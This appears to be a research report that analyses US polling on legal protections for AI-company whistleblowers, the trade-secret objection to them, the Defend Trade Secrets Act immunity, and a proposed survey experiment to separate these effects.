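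The questions also covered different proposals. The 2024 proposal would have protected people who leak to the public, and nothing suggests that the question named any sponsors. In 2026 the disclosures would go to the government, by then the Trump administration, which some Democrats may have found less appealing than a leak to a newspaper. The responses to AIPI's question about government safety tests are consistent with this, since 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans opposed the tests. Testing this explanation would require a poll that varied the recipient of the disclosure.

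Most voters in both parties still support whistleblower protections. Total support was 69% in both of AIPI's 2024 polls on whistleblowers and again in 2026. The exact match is a coincidence, since each figure could easily have been a few points higher or lower. But three quite different proposals got similar support, even though the 2026 question included a warning about leaks, so respondents may be paying more attention to the general idea than to the details.

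### Other polls in 2026

Pollsters asked a great many questions about AI in the year of the midterm elections, but hardly any about whistleblowers.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did not ask about whistleblowers in its two earlier polls, one in House districts and one in Senate states. Its *New Polling* (2026) announced the results of both. The polls covered 6,799 likely voters in total and asked about safety tests, legal liability, export controls, cybersecurity and the powers of the states. The federal bill was already eight months old, and both polls included voters in Iowa, the state Grassley represents. AIPI also gave little prominence to the June result. Its report on that poll includes the whistleblower figures for Democrats and Republicans but not the overall 69%, and the report's main findings do not mention whistleblowers.

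In a much larger project, University of Maryland researchers surveyed more than 39,000 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts between May and August, as well as national samples in February and March, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The seven AI questions released from the February national survey cover tests for new AI programs, audits, deepfakes, a new federal agency and international treaties. None mentions whistleblowers, but the researchers have withheld the other 52 questions for future release, and one of those could be relevant.

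The Maryland results are consistent with AIPI's finding that AI divides the parties very little. On all seven questions, the national gap between Democrats and Republicans was six points or less, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two sets of polls are not fully independent, because the university also got some of its respondents from Cint.

Respondents to the Maryland poll hardly ever declined to answer, and between 74% and 86% favoured each proposal. AIPI offered a "not sure" option, which 17% chose on the whistleblower bill, while 69% supported it. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 83%. A pollster who pressed everyone to choose might therefore have reported support well above 69%, even if people were no more enthusiastic about the bill.

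In October, the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm, Inquire, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio about ten AI safety measures. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every measure won at least 73% support in both states. The memo names six of them, including government tests before release, parental controls and a rule that chatbots must say they are AI, but none of the six concerns whistleblowers. If one of the other four does, at least 73% of respondents in each state supported it, which would be a valuable result from a Republican pollster. The memo does not say who paid for the poll.

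Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First Action, an advocacy group tied to three political action committees, planned to send candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general a questionnaire covering whistleblower protections, transparency, child safety and national security. The candidates' answers might affect the bill's future more than another poll would, but they are not evidence of what voters think.

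| Poll in 2026 | Respondents | Question on AI whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, House districts, January | 2,830 likely voters | No |
| AIPI, Senate states, February | 3,969 likely voters | No |
| University of Maryland, national, February | 2,509 adults | None among the seven AI questions released |
| AIPI, national, June | 1,007 likely voters | Yes, on the federal bill |
| Inquire, Iowa and Ohio, October | 1,005 likely voters | None among the six measures named in press coverage |

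All of these polls are American. European results would be hard to compare with them because the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A German who says the law should protect AI whistleblowers may just be approving of existing rules.

### Distrust of AI companies

Americans may support the protections because they distrust the people who run AI companies and want employees to be able to report them. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 74% of respondents distrusted the companies' leaders. Demand Progress found in November 2025 that 70% of likely voters distrusted the companies to give safety enough priority, while 12% trusted them to do so.

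Distrust of AI companies and support for the bill are both high, but that does not show that distrust causes the support. If it does, people who distrust the companies should support the bill more than people who trust them. No published poll appears to report support for whistleblower protections separately for these two groups, so the explanation has only been tested indirectly.

In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies on safety, but Democrats were no more supportive of the whistleblower bill than Republicans. This suggests that distrust did not strongly affect support for the bill.

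Distrust of the companies could still explain support for the bill, because even a strong effect could produce only a small gap between the parties. Suppose that 78% of people who distrust the companies support the bill, and 48% of everyone else. With 70% of voters distrustful, total support would be 69%, exactly what AIPI found. Support would be about 71% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans, and AIPI's poll was too small to rule out a six-point gap.

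AIPI's June poll allows a second test of whether distrust of AI companies drives support for the whistleblower bill, because AIPI also asked who should lead on safety standards. 24% chose the companies, 62% chose the government and 14% were not sure. Choosing the companies is a rough sign of trust in them, although someone who distrusts both might choose either. If distrust drives support, groups that chose the companies more often should have supported the bill less.

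| Group | Prefer company-led standards | Support the whistleblower bill | Support the safety-testing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 35 | 51 | 46 |
| Aged 35–49 | 22 | 68 | 72 |
| Aged 50–64 | 32 | 74 | 76 |
| Aged 65 and over | 15 | 78 | 83 |
| Men | 30 | 71 | 73 |
| Women | 19 | 67 | 70 |
| College graduates | 21 | 78 | 80 |
| Not college graduates | 26 | 64 | 66 |
| White | 20 | 74 | 76 |
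| Black | 40 | 56 | 57 |
| Did not vote, or voted for others | 17 | 51 | 55 |

The youngest and oldest voters fit the explanation well, as do Black and white voters, but some other groups do not. Voters aged 50 to 64 were nearly as willing as the youngest to leave standards to the companies, but 74% of them supported the bill. Men were more willing than women to trust the companies and no less supportive of whistleblowers. People who had not voted for a major candidate in 2024 were among the least willing to let companies lead, but only about half of them supported the bill.

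The last two columns are much more alike, with support for protecting whistleblowers within five points of support for safety tests in every group. The two questions came one after the other and had the same format, which would make the answers more similar. But most respondents also seem to have been answering a broader question about whether AI companies need stricter rules. That attitude may well come from distrust, fear of the technology, and a general liking for whistleblowers, which Marist found before most people had heard of AI companies.

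Comparisons between groups cannot show whether the same people supported both government-led standards and the whistleblower bill, because a pattern among groups need not hold among the individuals in them. The totals show only that between 31% and 62% of the sample chose both, since 62% favoured the standards and 69% favoured the bill. AIPI has the individual answers and could publish the breakdown without new interviews.

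## Safety disclosure against trade secrets

The main objection to protecting AI whistleblowers is that some of them will give away valuable secrets. AIPI put a version of this objection to voters in June 2026, and 69% still supported the federal bill. This is weak evidence that voters have weighed disclosure against secrecy and chosen disclosure, partly because the objection is much stronger against leaks to the public than against confidential reports to a regulator.

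### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, and a court can't undo the disclosure. An engineer might be able to describe in one page a training method that took her company years to develop. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower protections, accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees "steal from their former employers with impunity" and pass technical secrets to competitors. Whistleblower laws also tend to protect employees who are honestly mistaken, so a company could lose a secret over a danger that never existed.

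Even honest and careful employees could do damage by disclosing a safety evaluation, which may describe how a model works and which prompts defeat its safeguards. Handing over the whole document is easier and more convincing than summarising it, but the evidence that a model is dangerous may then also serve as instructions for misusing it. Sending the document to the government still leaves some risk, since an agency has to store it securely and decide who may read it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) warn in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that California might by default have no clear chain of command for handling such information.

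The advocates' fullest reply is in *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a June 2025 paper from four groups that support the federal bill. It argues that whistleblowers often do not need to reveal a secret. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the company's method of testing it is. An employee who does need secret material to prove her point can give it in confidence to the authorities, who have no reason to build a competing product.

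The federal safety rule on highly hazardous chemicals is a precedent for this kind of sharing. It requires employers to give trade-secret information to people who investigate accidents or audit compliance, but lets employers demand confidentiality agreements. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, which would reduce the risk of leaks and make it more likely that somebody acts on a report.

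The paper also argues that whistleblowers have rarely harmed a company by revealing trade secrets, and that in the known cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Its example is Theranos, where three whistleblowers exposed a blood-testing technology that did not work. This is the weakest part of the reply. An employee who passes a secret to a competitor has good reason to hide it, so the shortage of public examples does not prove much.

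The advocates have the better argument on confidential reports to the government. They have no comparable argument for protecting leaks to the press, and the paper does not offer one, since its model law would prohibit public disclosure of trade secrets. It is much harder to decide whether the law should ever protect an employee who takes secret material to a newspaper. The "right to warn" letter left that question unsettled, and the federal bill avoids it by protecting no disclosures to the press.

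### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Federal law already protects some whistleblowers who reveal trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets, but a late amendment by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley gave whistleblowers immunity. According to the law firm Troutman, the amendment was meant to stop employers from threatening whistleblowers with lawsuits for trade secret theft. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025.

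The wording appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in either of two ways:

- in confidence to a government official or an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law";
- in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

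The first of these depends on a suspected violation of law, the same limit that the letter's signers complained about in ordinary whistleblower statutes. If the California engineer whose team skipped a safety test suspects that her company lied to investors about the test, she can give the internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and claim the immunity. If she thinks the untested model is dangerous but knows of no law the company has broken, the immunity probably does not cover her, even if she tells the same official in confidence.

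| She gives a secret document to | To report a suspected violation of law | To report a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| A government official, in confidence | Immune | Probably not immune |
| Her lawyer | Immune | Probably not immune |
| A court, under seal | Immune | Immune |
| A newspaper | Not immune | Not immune |

The second and third rows together have an odd result. If the company fired her for reporting a danger that broke no law and she sued, she could file the secret document with the court under seal. But read literally, the law would give her no immunity for showing it to her own lawyer first, because a separate provision for retaliation suits also applies only to people who reported a suspected violation.

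Each new AI safety law narrows the gap a little by creating violations that employees can report. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, so an engineer who suspects a breach of it can now use the immunity to report it. The immunity covers "suspected" violations, so she does not have to be right. But it requires that she disclose the information "solely" to report or investigate a violation, so it may not protect her if she also hopes to influence policy or embarrass her boss.

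Even where it applies, the immunity blocks only claims under trade secret law. It does not stop the company from firing the whistleblower, and its text does not mention lawsuits for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. It also does not excuse her if she got the material through unauthorised access, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

Many employees may not know that the immunity exists. Employers must mention it in any contract about confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that does. The penalty for failing to do so is mild, since the employer only loses the ability to recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI worker had never heard of any government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the company's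 confidentiality agreements.

The paper proposes extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against someone who reported a substantial and specific danger, but it appears to leave the immunity unchanged. A company that could not fire an engineer for such a report might still threaten to sue her over it. Few companies would want the publicity of suing an employee for warning the government, and a court might treat the lawsuit as retaliation, but an engineer deciding whether to speak could not count on either.

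### Why two results of 69% do not settle the matter

AIPI's polls in June 2024 and June 2026 both found 69% support for whistleblower protections, although only the second is known to have warned respondents about leaks. Almost everything else also differed between the polls, so the matching results are weak evidence that the warning made little difference.

| | June 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
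| Recipient of the disclosure | The public | The government |
| Warning about leaks | None reported | Yes |
| Sponsors named | None reported | One from each party |
| Respondents | 1,481 voters | 1,007 likely voters |
| Effective sample | 384 | 544 |
| Support | 69 | 69 |

If voters prefer reports to the government over leaks to the public, changing the recipient could have added 10 points to support and the warning could have taken 10 away, leaving the total at 69%. Changes in public opinion over two years, the mention of a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, or the switch to likely voters could also have hidden an effect of the warning.

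The difference between the two polls also has a margin of error of about six points, so even if only the warning had changed, it could have raised or lowered support by several points without producing a detectable difference.

The warning in the 2026 question was also fairly mild. It shared a sentence with a complaint about costly legal disputes, so we can't tell from the poll which of the two bothered the 14% who opposed the bill. It also presented leaks as a problem for companies, which most voters distrust. An opponent of the bill would have done better to mention China, because voters who care little about a company's secrets may still care a good deal about a foreign government getting them. In the same survey, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between two goals for AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI technology away from America's enemies, while 17% chose giving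 developers the freedom to innovate.

### What happened when AIPI added an objection

The closest thing to a direct test comes from polling on a different subject, mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies. In January 2025, AIPI asked 1,228 people about such standards, first without any opposing argument and then with arguments from both sides. In June 2026, it asked about a similar policy, with both sides' arguments in a single question.

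| Question | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rules, asked plainly (January 2025) | 68 | 9 | 23 |
| Cybersecurity rules, with both arguments (January 2025) | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Cybersecurity rules, with both arguments (June 2026) | 70 | 14 | 17 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with both arguments (June 2026) | 69 | 14 | 17 |

In January 2025, hearing the objection lowered support for the rules by four points and raised opposition by six, so net support fell from 59 points to 49. Opposition rose from 8% to 16% among Democrats and from 12% to 16% among Republicans.

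The drop in support is small but probably not due to chance in sampling. The same people answered both questions, so an unusual sample would affect both answers in much the same way. Given the poll's stated margin of error of 3.5 points, chance could explain a four-point drop only if about a third of respondents had moved into or out of support between the two questions. Rounding could lower that share somewhat, but many people would still have had to switch within a minute or two.

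It is less clear whether the objection caused the drop, because AIPI also changed the answer options. It first asked whether people supported or opposed the policy, and then whether they agreed more with those arguing for the requirements or those arguing against them. A respondent might support the requirements but think the critics made the better point, so some of the drop may come from the new options.

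Asking the same people twice could have hidden part of the objection's effect, because people who have just supported a policy may not want to contradict themselves. A fresh group of respondents might have reacted more strongly. Every respondent presumably saw the questions in the same order, so the poll cannot show how large this problem was.

The plain question was not neutral either, because it included the main argument for the standards, that they would protect AI technology "from theft by foreign adversaries". The comparison is therefore between responses after hearing only the case for the standards and responses after hearing both sides.

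The bigger difficulty is applying the result to whistleblowers. The objection in January 2025 was that the rules would be burdensome, deter innovation and make AI less accessible, which had nothing to do with leaks. The rules were meant to protect companies' secrets, so a voter who worried about leaks had a reason to support them.

Wording can also change support even when respondents read no objection. In the same poll, 56% supported giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that wrote voluntary standards, a permanent basis in law. The next question described a bill that would do this and also set up testing facilities, prize competitions and shared datasets. Support fell to 47%, a drop more than twice as large as the one that followed the objection to cybersecurity rules.

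The polls on California's SB 1047 suggested that objections had a larger effect, of up to about 18 points, though differences in how the pollsters described the bill probably explain part of that gap. If the leak warning lowered support for the whistleblower bill by 4 to 18 points, AIPI would have found 73% to 87% support without it in June 2026. This estimate is very rough because neither comparison involved whistleblowers or trade secrets.

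Another possibility is that many respondents were answering a broader question about regulating AI companies, as the breakdown by group also suggested. In the last two rows of the table, both from June 2026, a proposal to make companies guard their technology got almost the same answers as a proposal that, according to its opponents, might help employees leak it. If respondents were answering the broader question, the 69% is weak evidence of how voters would weigh trade secrets if they thought about them.

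### What pollsters asked about Frances Haugen

Americans have been able to judge one famous case of a technology worker giving confidential documents to the press. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal company research to the Wall Street Journal, then appeared on "60 Minutes" and testified before the Senate. The Washington Post's *Facebook’s data is a sociological gold mine. Outside scholars need access* describes documents showing that Facebook knew Instagram was worsening girls' body-image problems.

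Pollsters mostly asked about Facebook and rarely about what Haugen had done. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021) surveyed 2,200 adults within days of her Senate testimony. Only one of the 72 results tables listed in its index mentions a whistleblower, and it covers how much people had heard about the testimony. No table covers whether she was right to take the documents or whether the law should protect her.

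Morning Consult's *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021) reports that 68% of adults wanted Congress to make Facebook publicly disclose its internal research. Haugen had leaked this kind of material, so about two thirds of the public did not think the company had a strong claim to keep it secret. But under such a law the company would have to publish the research itself, so no employee would decide what to release, and respondents read no argument against the law. The research was also about harm to users, and people might feel differently about a product's code.

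Other polls from that autumn are even less useful. Leger's *North American Tracker (October 13, 2021)* (2021) found that 59% of Americans and 64% of Canadians thought Haugen's claims were true, but it's possible to believe her claims without approving of the leak. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken in the days after the testimony, 52% of respondents rated Facebook's handling of misinformation "poor", according to The Hill's *70 percent of Americans say Facebook, Twitter do more harm than good*. A CNN poll reported by National Review found that 53% wanted more federal regulation of Facebook.

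Opponents of a disclosure can also attack the person who made it. Grow Progress' *Regulating Facebook* describes a message test run with the Strategic Victory Fund, a political group. Messages that portrayed Haugen as a Democratic operative made Republicans less willing to support stricter regulation of Facebook. Messages that appealed to conservative values, or came from a Republican senator, reversed the effect. The test measured support for regulation, not for whistleblower protections, but it suggests that a real leak could divide Republicans and Democrats more than AIPI's questions about unnamed employees did.

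### Telling a manager, a regulator or a newspaper

No published poll appears to have varied who receives an AI whistleblower's disclosure. Psychologists have done this for other kinds of wrongdoing and found that the recipient matters a great deal.

In an experiment in Germany, 742 people imagined being doctors in a hospital where a member of their team was billing a health insurer for treatment that patients had not received. Another colleague found out and, depending on the version, kept quiet, told the hospital's compliance department, told the authorities or told a national newspaper. Participants then rated the moral character of the colleague who found out on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers had earlier run a smaller version with 125 people.

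| What the colleague did | Average rating, 742 people | Average rating, 125 people |
|---|---|---|
| Told the compliance department | 4.07 | 4.34 |
| Told the authorities | 3.87 | 4.05 |
| Told a newspaper | 2.83 | 3.38 |
| Kept quiet | 2.64 | 2.70 |

In the larger experiment, participants rated the colleague slightly lower when he went to the authorities than when he reported internally, but more than a full point lower when he went to a newspaper. They rated the colleague who went to a newspaper only slightly higher than one who had done nothing about the fraud. The participants were volunteers and may not resemble the German public, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the choice of recipient caused the difference in ratings among those who took part.

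This finding may not apply to American voters' views on AI whistleblowers. The colleague went straight to the newspaper, and participants might have judged him less harshly if he had tried the compliance department first. The wrongdoing was also plainly illegal. Most importantly, participants judged his character, not his legal rights. A voter can think poorly of someone who goes to the press and still want the law to stop his employer from firing him.

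Still, if Americans also prefer disclosures to the authorities, support in the two AIPI polls should have risen between 2024 and 2026, because the question changed from leaks to the public to reports to the government. It stayed at 69%, so something must have offset the increase, and the warning about leaks is an obvious candidate. The equal totals would then be weak evidence that the objection lowers support.

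### An experiment that would separate the effects

A pollster could settle much of this with one survey that varied two things at random. Half the respondents would read about an AI employee who reports a danger to a federal agency, and the other half about one who reports it to a newspaper. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also read the objection about trade secrets. Everyone would then answer the same question, with the same options, about whether the law should stop the company from punishing the employee.

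| | No objection | Trade-secret objection |
|---|---|---|
| Employee tells a federal agency | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Employee tells a newspaper | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions should otherwise have the same wording, including any argument in favour of protection. They should also describe the same danger, since American survey experiments on government whistleblowers have found that public support depends on how serious the wrongdoing is. The objection should be one that an opponent would be happy to use, such as a warning that secrets might reach competitors or foreign governments. A critic of the federal bill could help write it, as Dean Ball did for AIPI's poll on SB 1047. The question should not name any sponsors.

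The number of respondents depends on how small an effect the pollster wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = design effect × 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the expected level of support and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of size d). With support near 69% and a difference of five points, each group needs about 1,340 people if the design effect is 1, or about 2,500 if it is 1.85, as in AIPI's June 2026 poll.

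The survey would therefore need about 5,000 people. Both comparisons can use the same respondents, because half of them read about the newspaper and half read the objection. AIPI interviewed 6,799 likely voters in its two polls in early 2026, so it could run a survey of this size. Splitting its June sample of 1,007 in half would have been much less useful, because an effect would have needed to be about 11 points to have the same chance of being detected.

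A pollster short of money could reduce the total to about 2,700 by analysing the answers without weights. Random assignment would still make the groups comparable, but the result would describe the panel and might not hold for voters in general.

It is considerably harder to test whether the objection reduces support more when the employee goes to a newspaper than when the recipient can keep the information confidential. This comparison matters most for the trade-secret debate because confidentiality answers the objection only in the second case. The test is harder because it compares two differences, and all four versions contribute sampling error. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between the two effects would require about 20,000 people. A survey of 5,000 would have the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap, and the German results suggest that the recipient could matter enough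 to produce one.
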